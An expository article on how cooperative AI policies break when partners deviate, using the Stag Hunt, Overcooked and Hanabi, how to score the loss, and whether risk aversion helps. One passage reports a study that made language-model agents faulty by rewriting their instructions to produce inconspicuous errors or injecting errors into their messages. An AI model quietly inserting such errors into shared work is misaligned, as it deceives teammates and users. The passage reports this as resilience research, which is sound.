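# Robustness of cooperative policies to partner deviations, and whether risk aversion improves it

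## Cooperative policies and why they come to depend on one partner

A cooperative policy is a rule for acting that a computer program learns in order to do a task with a partner. The partner may be another program, as when two language models work on the same mathematics problem, or a person, as when a robot shares a warehouse floor with the staff. These programs usually learn by practising with one partner, and they often do much worse once that partner makes mistakes, stops doing its share or is replaced. A policy is robust to partner deviations if it keeps most of its performance in such cases. In 2026 researchers tested whether training a program to be cautious about what its partner will do makes it more robust.

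In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together, here on a grid. Both cooks received 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one into the pot. A cook lost 0.2 points for each move it made, and the penalty for a collision was 2. The cooks learned by trial and error over many rounds with each other. Under the standard training method, one of the two always ended up avoiding movement. Its partner carried the onions, which earned points for both, so the idle cook scored well. When the researchers paired cooks from different training runs, pairs of two idle cooks failed because neither carried the onions.

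Each cook is an *agent*, which here means anything that observes a situation and acts in it. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The points that an agent collects over a whole round add up to its *return*. In the kitchen these points have two parts: a *shared reward*, which is the same for everybody, and a *private cost*, which falls only on the agent that makes the effort. Qu and colleagues write the payoff of agent i as

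u_i(a_1, …, a_N) = R(a_1, …, a_N) − c_i(a_i),

where a_1 to a_N are the actions of the N agents, R is the shared reward and c_i is the private cost. Suppose that a cook needs ten movements to fetch one onion and put it in the pot. That cook earns 11 − 2 = 9 points for the trip. The cook who stood still earns 11.

In *self-play*, an agent is trained or tested with the partner it learned alongside. In *cross-play*, it is paired with a partner from another training run or another training method. Most cooperative agents train in self-play, which optimizes only the return that these particular partners get together. Behavior that works only with the current partner can raise that return just as well as behavior that would work with any partner. Training therefore does not favor the more general behavior, and testing in self-play does not show which kind the agent has learned.

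In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Qu and colleagues interpret the idle cook and its busy partner as an equilibrium of this sort. The idle cook would be penalized for every movement if it joined in, and the busy cook would lose the reward if it stopped. Because the definition holds the other agents' policies fixed, a policy can be part of a Nash equilibrium even if it is a terrible reply to a slightly different partner.

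### The Stag Hunt and the choice among equilibria

The Stag Hunt is a classic two-player game in which this exposure to the partner is easy to calculate. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare without knowing the other's choice. It takes both hunters to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below, with the row player's first, are from the experiments in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026).

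| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching to hare, since 2 is less than 4. If both hunt hare, neither gains by switching to stag, since 0 is less than 2. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. (There is a third, in which each hunter tosses a fair coin, and it gives both of them 2 on average.)

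The stag equilibrium is *payoff-dominant*: it gives both players a higher payoff than the other equilibrium. In a symmetric two-action game like this one, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to take either action. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an average payoff of 4p and hunting hare always has a payoff of 2, so the two are equal at p = 1/2. A risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average payoff, should hunt stag if p is above 1/2 and hare if p is below 1/2.

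Gonzales and colleagues call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. Strictly speaking, the two equilibria tie at these payoffs, because a risk-neutral player is indifferent between stag and hare when the partner hunts stag exactly half the time. If a hare were worth 3 instead of 2, the partner would have to hunt stag more than three quarters of the time for stag to be the better choice, and hare would be strictly risk-dominant. The label matters less than the difference in risk. A hare hunter is certain of 2 points, while a stag hunter's average return depends on how reliable the partner is: 4 if the partner always turns up, 3.6 if the partner turns up nine times in ten, and 2.8 if seven times in ten. When the partner hunts stag half the time, even a slightly risk-averse player will therefore choose hare.

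Agents come to depend on one partner partly because a game can have several equilibria. Training settles on one of them, and small chance events can determine which. Two pairs of agents that learn the Stag Hunt separately may end up in different equilibria, with one pair hunting stag and the other hunting hare. Each agent's choice makes sense with its own partner, but if the pairs swap members, a stag hunter is matched with a hare hunter and gets nothing.

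A second game in Gonzales and colleagues' paper shows that very small estimation errors can be enough to make coordination fail. Both players receive 1 if they both choose the first action, α if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Under the usual rules for selecting an equilibrium, players choose the first action when α is below 1 and the second when it is above 1. Suppose one agent estimates α at 0.99 and the other at 1.01. Their estimates are almost the same, but they choose different actions and get nothing. Learned estimates always contain some error, so this is a practical worry for any training method that computes a Nash equilibrium from them.

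### Conventions

In the Stag Hunt the equilibria differ in what they pay. Often they do not differ at all, and then the choice among them is a pure convention, like driving on the left. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the trouble with a game in which two players choose one of three actions at the same time and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell:

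| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that train together in self-play can reach the best possible score, 2, by both choosing action 1 or both choosing action 2, and nothing in the game favours either convention. If half of all pairs settle on each, agents from different pairs score 2 in half of their meetings and −2 in the other half, for an average of 0. Action 3 scores 1 with any partner, but self-play doesn't favour it because 1 is less than 2. If an agent believes its partner will play action 1 with probability q and action 2 otherwise, its expected score from action 1 is 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2, which exceeds the 1 guaranteed by action 3 only if q is above three quarters.

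Real tasks contain many such choices, and the cooperative card game Hanabi is full of them. The players try to build one stack of cards for each colour in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everybody's cards except their own, so they have to rely on hints from the others, and a hint names a colour or a number. Good teams give these hints extra meaning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. So if one team learns that a hint about blue also means, say, "play your newest card", another team could just as well attach that meaning to red.

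Forkel and colleagues measured what this costs. They trained several Hanabi teams for each number of players with the same program, and the runs differed only in their random starting point. Then they formed new teams by taking each player from a different run. With the entropy weight (a training setting that rewards random behaviour) at a low value, the average scores were these:

| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
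|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

These policies play Hanabi almost perfectly in self-play, but four of them from four different training runs score only about a third of a point when they play together. Self-play scores alone don't show this gap. A higher entropy weight closes most of it, so the collapse is not inherent to Hanabi.

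Partners who play like people cause similar difficulties. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games and about 46,500 three-player games from a Hanabi website. In two-player games, the stand-ins averaged 22.76 with each other, while an agent trained only in self-play averaged 10.16 with them. With three players, the averages were 20.86 and 6.34, and the self-play agent's median score was zero. These results come from a single training run, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the gap is far too big to be explained by luck with the cards.

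Low cross-play scores can come from situations an agent has never seen, as well as from clashing conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the original Overcooked kitchens. In one layout, agents averaged 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play. The study then recorded positions that arise when agents from different runs play together, and used them as starting points for further self-play. Cross-play rose to 140, even though agents from different runs never trained together and so had no chance to agree on conventions. Most of the earlier failures therefore came from unfamiliar positions. A partner who stands in an unusual place or leaves a plate on the wrong counter can be enough to make an agent fail.

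Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where conventions do matter. In one, the first cook can see the recipe but only the second can prepare the dish. The first cook can press a button that reveals the recipe, for a penalty, or signal it with a private code, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Self-play agents learned such codes and averaged 154 with their own partners but −55 with strangers, with wide variation between pairings. Scores can fall below zero because wrong dishes lose points. The extra starting positions helped only a little here, and the score with strangers was still negative, at −17. Practice in more situations makes an agent steadier, but it doesn't teach the agent the code another partner uses.

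### Free-riding

The idle cook had learned to leave the penalized part of a shared task to its partner, which economists call *free-riding*. This differs from the earlier cases because the two cooks had no code between them and the idle one was not confused. This kind of free-riding requires penalties that fall on individual players. Hanabi has none, since all players receive the same score and giving a hint penalizes no one in particular, so it cannot explain the Hanabi results. The usual versions of Overcooked also reward both cooks equally, but Qu and colleagues added penalties for movement and collisions to tempt the cooks to do less.

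The result is relevant beyond that design because effort uses up resources in many real settings: a robot drains its battery, and a company pays for every calculation its software makes. Self-play also hides the problem unusually well, because the team's return looks good as long as some agent does the work. The idle cook is more dependent than the busy one, since it needs a partner who will do everything, while the busy cook has at least learned to carry onions. Why risk aversion might discourage free-riding is a question for the theory of shared work.

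### What can go wrong with a partner

A *partner deviation* is any departure by the partner from the behaviour the agent trained with. The mildest kind is a slip, where a partner that knows what to do occasionally does something else. An incompetent partner makes more regular mistakes, for instance because it never learned to fetch a plate. A slacking partner could do its share but doesn't. A partner can also be able and willing but follow a different convention. The most severe kind is a hostile partner, which picks whatever action hurts the agent most.

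In the Stag Hunt, these kinds of deviation have much the same effect, because a partner can only let the stag hunter down by not hunting the stag. In larger tasks, their effects differ. If the other cook slacks, an agent can carry more onions itself, but this does not help if the other cook uses a different code. Similarly, a Hanabi player cannot make up for bad hints by working harder, because it still cannot see its own cards. Precautions against a hostile partner may also be wasteful with a clumsy one. A result about one kind of deviation therefore may not apply to the others, so it matters which kind an experiment used. Gonzales and colleagues, for example, tested their agents with partners who took a random or fixed action some of the time, and separately with partners from other training methods.

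An agent that is cautious about its partner's choices, rather than about chance events in the environment, may lose less when the partner deviates. The hare hunter loses nothing when the partner fails to appear, but earns half of what two stag hunters earn when everyone does appear, so it matters how losses are counted. Qu and colleagues argue that in some shared tasks caution can raise performance as well as protect it. Gonzales and colleagues found a trade-off in their Stag Hunt, where risk-averse agents gained steadiness but gave up a good part of the best attainable return.

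## How to perturb a partner and score what is lost

A robustness test needs a partner that deviates in a known way and a score for the resulting loss. Researchers have many options for both, and either choice can reverse the ranking of two policies, even in a game as small as the Stag Hunt.

### Partners that deviate part of the time

Researchers often build the unreliable partner as a mixture of two policies. At each decision the partner follows its trained policy π with probability 1 − δ and another policy π̂ with probability δ. It therefore takes action a in situation s with probability

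π_δ(a | s) = (1 − δ) π(a | s) + δ π̂(a | s).

δ is the *deviation rate*. At δ = 0 the agent plays with the partner it trained with, and at δ = 1 it plays only with π̂. The choice of π̂ determines the kind of misbehaviour.

The simplest perturbation is to make the partner act at random. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) used random actions to imitate faulty motors, failed communication and power fluctuations in simulated tasks such as flying a swarm of quadrotors. Gonzales and colleagues also used a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, which the partner took whenever it deviated. They chose it because it disturbs the agent strongly, which makes differences between methods easier to see.

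Worst-case deviations are harsher. In the greedy version that Li and colleagues tested, the partner picks the action with the lowest estimated future return. If the training method provides no such estimate, the partner picks the action its trained policy was least likely to take. In the learned version, the partner follows a separate policy trained only to minimize the team's return.

The same deviation rate can lead to very different losses. For example, suppose a stag hunter's partner was also trained to hunt stag but deviates at δ = 0.3. As in the earlier table, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 2.

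| Deviation at δ = 0.3 | How often the partner hunts stag | Stag hunter's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action: stag | 100% | 4 |
| Random action | 85% | 3.4 |
| Fixed action: hare | 70% | 2.8 |
| Worst case | 70% | 2.8 |

When δ is 0.3 and deviations are random, the partner still plays stag in half of them, so it fails to play stag only 15% of the time. If the partner instead deviates to a fixed action and that action is stag, the deviation does no harm. A reader who knows only that δ was 0.3 can't tell which of these situations the agents faced.

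If δ is 1 and π̂ is hostile, the test may reveal nothing about the agent. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, pointed out that a hostile cook in Overcooked can block the spot where soup is delivered, so every policy scores zero. A low deviation rate avoids this by limiting how often the hostile partner can act. Reports of these tests therefore need to state the rate, but it isn't always clear. Li and colleagues give a rate of 0.2 in their main text for all tests that disturb a single agent's actions, but their appendix gives 1 for the learned worst case, which would mean that the disturbed agent's trained policy is never used.

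Replacement by an unseen partner is also a case of δ = 1, with π̂ taken from another training run, another training method or a person. It tests whether the agent can cope with unfamiliar conventions, which a low deviation rate hardly tests, because a partner that slips on one decision in ten still follows the agent's own conventions on the other nine. A Hanabi team could cope well with such slips and still fail badly when a stranger interprets a hint about blue differently. However, a stranger who behaves consistently gives the agent a pattern to learn during the game, which random slips do not.

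### From a single slip to a failed task

The Stag Hunt consists of one decision, but most cooperative tasks need many. Suppose that a task has k steps, that the partner must do its part at every step, and that a single slip ruins the task for good. If the slips are independent of each other, the pair succeeds with probability

(1 − δ)^k.

With δ = 0.1 and k = 10, the success rate is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The pair fails almost two tasks out of three, although the partner acts correctly in 90% of steps. A deviation rate of 0.01 has nearly the same effect over a hundred steps, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If both members of the pair deviate at a rate of 0.1, there are twenty chances to fail in ten steps, and the success rate drops to about 0.12.

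Most tasks allow some recovery from a failed step. If the pair can repeat a failed step until it succeeds, each step takes 1/(1 − δ) attempts on average, and ten steps take about 11.1 attempts at δ = 0.1. The pair then loses a tenth of its speed, instead of the 65% of successes it loses when no step can be repeated. Comparing deviation rates between two tasks is therefore nearly meaningless without some idea of how much recovery each task allows.

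The formula also fails when slips are clustered. A partner who is absent for one whole ten-step task in ten and perfect in the other nine has an average deviation rate of 0.1, the same as a partner who has an independent 10% chance of slipping at each decision. But the first partner spoils 10% of tasks, while the second spoils 65%. People who collaborate with a machine are probably more like the first partner, because they might take a phone call and then come back. The mixture model makes a fresh draw at every decision, so it represents an intermittent connection better than a distracted person.

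Li and colleagues measured recovery separately from performance under disturbance. They use *robustness* for the return an agent gets while the disturbance continues. To measure *resilience*, they start a new round from a situation that the disturbance produced and let every agent behave normally. Some policies recovered from many unusual starting positions but failed under constant interference, because the task needed precise movements. Others performed well under constant interference but failed when they started from an unusual position, often because such positions were rare in training. The agents in the original Overcooked kitchens had a similar weakness.

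### Retention, return and the best possible reply

Let J(δ) stand for the average return that an agent gets when its partner deviates at rate δ. Researchers can turn it into a score in several ways:

- *Absolute return* is J(δ) itself.
- *Worst-case return* is the lowest return that the agent gets with any partner in a stated set.
- *Retention* is J(δ)/J(0), the share of the undisturbed return that is left. Gonzales and colleagues scored their agents this way.
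- *Best-response gap* is J*(δ) − J(δ), where J*(δ) is the return that the best possible policy would get with the same perturbed partner. Game theorists call that policy the *best response* to the partner.

These scores disagree in the Stag Hunt. Each hunter is paired with a partner of its own kind, which switches to the other action with probability δ = 0.3, again. The stag hunter then earns 2.8 instead of 4, as before, and the hare hunter still earns 2. The team's return is the sum of both players' payoffs. When one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2, so the team's return falls from 8 to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 for the stag pair and from 4 to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 for the hare pair.

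| | Stag hunter | Hare hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Own return at δ = 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Own return at δ = 0.3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Own retention | 70% | 100% |
| Team return at δ = 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Team return at δ = 0.3 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Team retention | 77.5% | 85% |
| Best-response gap with the unreliable stag hunter | 0 | 0.8 |

The gap distinguishes the two policies only when they face the same partner, so the last line of the table pairs both with the stag hunter who deviates 30% of the time. Against that partner, stag yields 2.8 and is the best reply, while hare yields 2. With its own partner, each agent already makes the best reply, so both gaps would be zero. For example, against a partner who hunts hare 70% of the time, hare yields 2 and stag only 1.2.

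Hare is the more robust choice by retention. Stag is more robust by absolute return, with or without the deviations, and by the best-response gap with the shared partner. Worst-case return favors hare again if the set of partners includes one who always hunts hare, since the stag hunter then gets 0 and the hare hunter 2. The hare hunter's 100% retention correctly shows how little it depends on its partner, but it doesn't count the 2 points the hare hunter gave up before anybody deviated.

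Retention's second defect is that it depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding the same number to every payoff in the Stag Hunt gives no player a reason to act differently, and the stag hunter still loses 1.2 points, but its retention changes. If 10 is added, its return falls from 14 to 12.8, so retention is 91% instead of 70%. If 4 is subtracted, its undisturbed return is 0, so retention would require division by zero. If 5 is subtracted, its return falls from −1 to −2.2, so retention is 220%.

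Scores can be negative, as happened in OvercookedV2 when self-play agents were paired with partners they had not trained with. A ratio makes sense when zero has a natural meaning, such as no soup delivered, and the undisturbed return is well above zero. Many training schemes also give small bonuses for intermediate steps such as picking up an onion. These bonuses shift the zero point, which is easy to forget when comparing percentages from two papers.

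### How much of the loss was avoidable

The best-response gap makes it possible to split a loss into two parts. Let J*(0) be the best possible return with the undisturbed partner. Then

J*(0) − J(δ) = [J*(0) − J*(δ)] + [J*(δ) − J(δ)].

The first bracket is what even the best policy loses because the partner is unreliable, so no training method can recover it. The second bracket is the best-response gap, which a better policy would avoid. With the unreliable stag hunter as partner, the first bracket is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 for every policy. A policy that hunts stag loses nothing more, and one that hunts hare loses another 0.8.

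Two agents can have the same retention even though one could have avoided most of its loss and the other none. In the kitchen of Qu and colleagues, a trip with an onion earned each cook 11 points, and the cook who made it lost 2. Suppose that a round needs one such trip, and that the partner, who normally makes it, stands still 30% of the time. A cook who never moves earns 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 points on average, which is 70% of 11, the same retention as the stag hunter's. A cook who watches the partner, and goes when the partner doesn't, earns 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 9 = 10.4 points. Of the 3.3 points that the first cook loses, only 0.6 were unavoidable. A better policy would have saved the other 2.7, whereas the stag hunter had no way to do better.

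The gap is hard to measure because J*(δ) is unknown outside toy games. Researchers estimate J*(δ) by training a new agent against the perturbed partner, which takes a separate training run for every partner and deviation rate. If that agent falls short of the true optimum, the estimated gap is too small and the tested policy looks better than it is. The estimate also depends on what the new agent can observe and remember. For example, it may need memory to work out during a round that its partner has walked off. Even an accurate gap, if small with the usual partner, doesn't prove that the pair cooperates well, because two agents can respond optimally to each other in a poor equilibrium, as the hare pair does.

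### Choosing partners for the test

When an agent meets many partners, the usual score is its average return across all of them. This gives the most weight to partners with whom high scores are possible. Suppose the best response to one partner earns 200 and the best response to a clumsier one earns 40. An agent that gets 180 and 10 has a higher average (95) than an agent that gets 150 and 36 (93), even though it earns only a quarter of what was possible with the clumsier partner. The second agent earns at least three quarters of what was possible with each partner.

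*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides each return by an estimate of what the best response would earn with the same partner. The agents in the example then average 0.58 and 0.83, so their order changes. The toolkit is named after *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with a new partner without further training. Its score, best-response proximity, averages only the middle half of the ratios so that a few extreme partners don't dominate. This score is a ratio version of the best-response gap and, like retention, depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. For example, the hare hunter with the unreliable stag hunter scores 2/2.8, or 71%, but adding 10 to every payoff raises this to 94%.

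Wang and colleagues create partners unlike those an agent has trained with by giving each candidate partner its own reward function. The candidate earns the game's normal reward, plus or minus points for particular events. The other player earns only the normal reward and learns to work with the candidate, so the same training run also yields the estimated best response. The event points give candidates unusual habits, but because they also earn the game's reward, they have no incentive to sabotage the game.

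Wang and colleagues then look for the subset of candidates whose best responses differ most. They describe each best response by counting events in its rounds. For a set of two, their measure of difference is the squared area of the parallelogram spanned by the two lists of counts, which is zero if the lists are proportional. Comparing the partners' own behaviour would work less well, because two partners can behave quite differently and still require the same response. To include less skilled partners, the researchers add earlier versions of the chosen ones, saved at the point in training when they reached about half their final score.

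A comparison with human players gives some support for the method. In two Overcooked kitchens, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their results with people, then with several kinds of artificial partner. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order.

| Partners used for the ranking | Coordination ring | Counter circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
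| Stand-ins trained on human games | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained in self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the difference between the first two rows rests on very little data. The bottom right figure is more informative. In the counter circuit, the method that ranked first in a test with self-play agents ranked fourth with people.

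Using the toolkit, Wang and colleagues also found a weakness that average returns can hide. They split the partners into a stronger and a weaker half by self-play performance. Relative to the best response, current training methods did worse with the stronger half. They attribute this to too few experts of different styles among the training partners. Enlarging the training population helped less with the stronger half than with the weaker half.

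The choice of kitchen layout matters as much as the choice of partner. In two layouts common in earlier studies, where the cooks share few resources and hardly have to adapt to each other, all the methods scored about equally well, including plain self-play. Differences appeared when Wang and colleagues made the cooks pass ingredients in both directions, share a narrow corridor or prepare several recipes. In a small football scenario, self-play scored 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.24), while five methods that train an agent with a population of partners scored between 0.75 and 0.81. The intervals for those five overlap so much that their order means little.

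Before these tools existed, Knott and colleagues borrowed a practice from software engineering, where programmers check unusual cases with small separate tests. They argued that an average over ordinary games misses rare situations, some of which will certainly come up once enough people use a system. They first tested with human partners, but people differed so much that only an enormous sample would have shown anything.

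Knott and colleagues test an Overcooked agent in situations that each have one obviously right response. The partner may act at random. It may also stand still, in which case the agent should take over its tasks, or block a dispenser the agent needs, in which case the agent should fetch the same item from a counter. Other tests change the situation rather than the partner, for example by leaving a finished soup on a counter. They ran each test 50 times and scored the agent by its share of successes.

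None of the learning agents scored above 65%. A planning program that the researchers wrote by hand reached 86% on the unusual situations and 95% on the partner tests that need no memory, so the tests were passable and the agents of 2021 were not very robust. Training from varied starting positions, taken from games between people, raised the test scores, but the average return with a set of 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell, depending on the training partners. A researcher who looked only at average return would have dropped a change that made the agents more robust.

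A failed unit test shows what went wrong. But unit tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and Knott and colleagues left out cases where several responses would be reasonable. The tests also don't measure how severe a failure is, so an agent that hesitates for a few seconds fails in the same way as one that never moves again.

### Which agent fails, and how

In the pairs considered so far, only one partner can deviate. In larger teams, it also matters who deviates and what the mistakes look like. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using teams of language models that wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences and judged texts. They made one agent faulty at a time without telling the others. One method rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make inconspicuous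 errors. The other intercepted the agent's messages and inserted errors, by default in 20% of the lines of every message. This second method can vary both the share of messages with errors, which corresponds to δ, and the share of faulty lines within a message.

The teams had three structures. In a linear team each agent passes its work to the next, in a flat team all agents talk to each other, and in a hierarchical team one agent sits above others who discuss the work. The paper's abstract gives average drops of 23.7% for linear teams, 10.5% for flat ones and 5.5% for hierarchical ones. But the conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, and no average of these comes to 5.5%. If the higher figures are right, hierarchical teams have little or no advantage over flat ones. There were only two teams of each kind. One linear team and one flat team only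 wrote code, the task that suffered most from errors, so the structures were not compared on quite the same tasks. All the teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are now much weaker than the best models.

Huang and colleagues also found that, in two coding teams, errors did more damage when they came from the agent that hands out the work than from the agent that writes the code. One team scored 25.3 in the first case and 29.3 in the second, and the other scored 22.0 and 26.8. A test that disturbs only the lowest-ranking agent would miss this difference.

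Damage need not grow steadily with the deviation rate, so testing at a single value of δ can be misleading. When the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six teams improved, because the errors had become so obvious that other agents asked for corrections. Some teams did better with errors than without. In one example, an agent noticed an inserted mistake and sent the code back, and the revision also fixed an older mistake that nobody had spotted. Retention can therefore exceed 100%, which usually means that the undisturbed team was working below its potential.

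Huang and colleagues also scored their remedies by the share of the loss they recovered. A team of three coding agents solved 76.2% of its programming problems undisturbed and 43.3% with a faulty coder. When the team also had an extra inspector and all agents were told to question each other's work, it solved 75.0%. The remedies recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96%. Both numbers are differences, so adding a constant to every score would not change the percentage, which avoids the problem with zero points. For a shared task with a sensible undisturbed baseline, this percentage is better to report than retention.

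Li and colleagues also varied who deviates, in a much larger study of 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotors, traffic and power grids. Their action tests disturbed either one agent strongly or all agents slightly. Other tests distorted what the agents saw or changed the physical environment. These are not partner deviations, although papers often use "robustness" for all of them.

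Policies that did well under one kind of disturbance did not reliably do well under another. Scores with disturbed actions were poor predictors of scores with disturbed observations, and scores with one badly disturbed agent were a limited guide to scores with all agents mildly disturbed. Li and colleagues call these properties uncorrelated, but their statistical tests show only that correlations are lower between different kinds of disturbance than within one kind. That is still reason not to infer from a good score with accidental errors that an agent will cope with deliberate sabotage.

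The severity of the disturbance also affects what a test measures. Under mild disturbance, the policies with the highest undisturbed return were also mostly the best when disturbed, but this link weakened as the disturbance did more damage. A test with a small deviation rate may therefore measure little more than ordinary skill, and a harsher test is needed to find out whether a policy is robust for any other reason.

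Technical settings, such as the learning rate or the type of network, affected the scores more than the choice of training algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. By picking the best settings for each task, Li and colleagues raised undisturbed return by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These figures are probably too high, because they used the same scores to pick the settings and to measure the gains. But if settings alone can produce even half of these gains, a new method may look more robust than its rivals merely because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

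### What a sound report contains

A study of robustness should report the returns J(0) and J(δ) in raw points, for both the agent and the team, before any ratio. With raw returns, readers can notice a low baseline, check where zero lies and compute retention themselves. They can't recover returns of 4 and 2.8 from a retention of 70% alone.

A report should describe the deviating partner in enough detail for another laboratory to rebuild it, including the deviation rate, the policy that takes over, which agent deviates, and whether deviations are independent or come in stretches. It should cover several rates, since the damage can jump suddenly or even shrink as the rate rises. It should also specify whether the partner is the one from training, because coping with a familiar partner's mistakes and working with a stranger require different abilities.

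An evaluation should include a reference policy trained against the same perturbed partner, at least for a few deviation rates. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the tested policy lost reward that no policy could have kept, as when a partner abandons a stag hunt, or reward it could have recovered, as when a cook stands idle instead of picking up the onion. The reference policy doesn't have to be optimal, because if it does much better than the tested policy, that is enough to show that much of the loss was avoidable.

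Results with unseen partners should show the spread as well as the average. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting 95% confidence intervals and the interquartile range. Results should also include the lowest score if a single bad partnership would do serious harm in practice.

Finally, a study needs enough rounds to measure how well its trained agents do, and enough training runs to measure how much the outcome varies from run to run. Gonzales and colleagues averaged 200 rounds at each deviation rate. In the one-decision Stag Hunt at δ = 0.3, that many rounds would fix the stag hunter's return to within about a quarter of a point, and its retention to between 64% and 76%. At this precision, a difference of a few percentage points between two methods could not be distinguished from noise. More rounds would narrow the range, but only for these particular agents. Another training run might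 end in the other equilibrium, where the agents hunt hare. Measuring how often that happens requires several runs per method, with equal effort spent tuning each method.

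## Risk aversion towards a partner's behaviour

Robustness tests measure how much a trained agent depends on its partner. To reduce that dependence during training, the agent needs an objective that values returns less when they depend on the partner's actions. *Strategic risk aversion* is such an objective, under which the agent values a policy below its average return if the return varies with those actions.

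### Chance in the environment and choices by the partner

An agent's return can vary because the environment is random, as when a wheel slips on a wet floor, or because its partner's behaviour varies. Control engineers have studied caution about the environment since the 1970s, but caution about the partner is a newer subject. In the Stag Hunt, which has no chance events, an agent that is cautious only about the environment plays exactly like a risk-neutral agent.

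Gonzales and colleagues treat the environment's randomness and the partner's behaviour as separate risks because the randomness stays the same throughout training, while the partner's policy changes as the partner learns. An agent that is cautious about its partner therefore has to keep reassessing the risk, and changes in its own policy in turn affect what the partner learns.

*Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025) gives each agent one setting for caution about the environment and another for caution about the other agents. In its example, two agents walk on a grid next to a cliff. An agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, and one that falls off the cliff gets −2 and stays there. Steps normally go in the intended direction 90% of the time, but only 50% when the agents are close together. In one run, the more cautious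 second agent kept away from the danger and never reached its goal, so its caution kept it from earning the reward. In another, the second agent was less cautious and reached its goal, while the first agent waited for the path to clear before setting off. Both runs are illustrations without measured returns.

Two earlier methods for cooperative teams, RMIX by Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2021) and RiskQ by Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), make agents cautious about the total return. RMIX rates each of an agent's options by the average of its worst estimated returns, and RiskQ applies several such measures to the team's return. Both methods count a bad round the same whether a motor or a teammate failed. Agents trained this way may well become wary of an unreliable teammate, but a designer can't make them more cautious about teammates without also making them more cautious about motor failures.

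An agent's own policy may also be random, but Mazumdar and colleagues exclude that randomness from the risk. Fiat and Papadimitriou had earlier shown that a game may have no equilibrium if players are also averse to their own randomness.

### The entropic valuation

The most common way to put a number on this caution is the *entropic risk measure*. Let x(a) be the probability that the trained partner takes action a, and let u(a) be the agent's payoff when it does. The risk-averse value of the agent's policy is

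V = −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τu)],

where E is the average over the partner's actions, log is the natural logarithm and τ is the degree of risk aversion. The exponential gives bad outcomes a much larger weight than good ones. When τ is close to 0, V is close to the average payoff minus τ/2 times the variance. As τ grows, V falls towards the worst payoff that the partner's behaviour can produce.

Take a stag hunter whose partner hunts stag 90% of the time, so that its payoff is 4 or 0 and averages 3.6. At τ = 1 the risk-averse value is

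−log(0.9 × e⁻⁴ + 0.1 × e⁰) = −log(0.1165) = 2.15.

Stag is worth 3.52 at τ = 0.1 but only 0.23 at τ = 10. Hare is worth 2 at every τ because its payoff never varies, so this agent still narrowly prefers stag at τ = 1.

Adding 10 to every payoff adds 10 to V and changes no decision, whereas with retention such a shift can change a ranking. Multiplying the payoffs, however, can change decisions. Multiplying them by ten, for example, gives the stag hunter 40 or 0 and the hare hunter 20. At τ = 1, stag is then worth 2.30 and hare 20, so the agent switches to hare although the game is the same. Dividing τ by ten as well restores the original choice, with values of 21.5 for stag and 20 for hare. A value of τ therefore means little without the scale of the rewards, because the same τ can produce mild caution in one task and extreme caution in another.

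### The imagined adversary

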